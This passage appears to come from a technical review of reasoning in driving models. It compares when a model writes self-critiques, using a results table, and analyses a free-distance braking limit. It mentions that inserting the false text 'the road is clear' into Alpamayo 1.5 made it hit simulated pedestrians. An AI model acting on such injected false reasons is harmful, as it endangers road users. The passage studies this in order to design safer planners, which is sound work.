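When a reason controls the path, a false reason can cause bad driving. Alpamayo 1.5 hit simulated pedestrians when Nguyen and colleagues inserted "the road is clear" into its text. Peng and colleagues showed that reasoning a model generates itself can also do harm. They compared letting their model decide when to write its critical paragraph with never allowing the paragraph and always requiring it.

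| When the model writes the paragraph | Error of best path | Average error | Overlap with the human's manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it chooses to (15% of outputs) | 0.77 m | 1.56 m | 0.921 |
| Never | 0.79 m | 1.49 m | 0.913 |
| Always | 0.93 m | 2.11 m | 0.857 |

When the model had to write a critique of its plan in every scene, its corrections made the manoeuvres less like the human driver's, and the paths got worse too. The model had learned to criticise its plan mainly in difficult scenes, so this requirement may have led it to find faults in good plans. These mistakes would have done less damage if the paths had not depended on the corrected list of manoeuvres.

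Letting the model choose whether to write a paragraph avoids most of the harm but doesn't clearly improve the driving. Compared with never writing one, the best of six paths was slightly better and the average path was slightly worse. The passenger also gets no such explanation for most of the drive.

Jain and colleagues found a similar loss in performance. They first improved the planner with two components that don't use the facts, raising its score on navhard from 41.2 to 51.8. They then used one fact, the free distance ahead, to limit how far the car could go. This raised the navhard score by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, and lowered the score by 2.0 points on navtest, a collection of mostly ordinary scenes.

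The limit helped in the 344 navtest scenes where the original planner made a serious mistake, raising the score there by 3.7 points. In all the others, it lowered the score by 2.1 points. If these averages stayed the same, the limit would be worthwhile only when the planner failed in more than

$$\frac{2.1}{3.7 + 2.1} \approx 36\%$$

of scenes, but it failed in about 3% of them. Even in the scenes where the limit helped, distances from the wrong scene worked about as well as the right ones. The benefit there probably came from stopping earlier, whatever the stated reason.

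The free-distance limit restricts the kind of harm a false fact can do, because it can shorten the planner's path but never lengthen it. If the vision-language model invents a red light, the car may stop for nothing, which can be dangerous with traffic behind. If the model misses a pedestrian, the planner's path doesn't change, and the planner may still brake on its own. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, a false "road is clear" can weaken braking that the images would otherwise have caused. A developer can therefore let a stated reason slow the car but not overrule the planner's own braking. The reason will then explain only the changes it makes to the planner's path.
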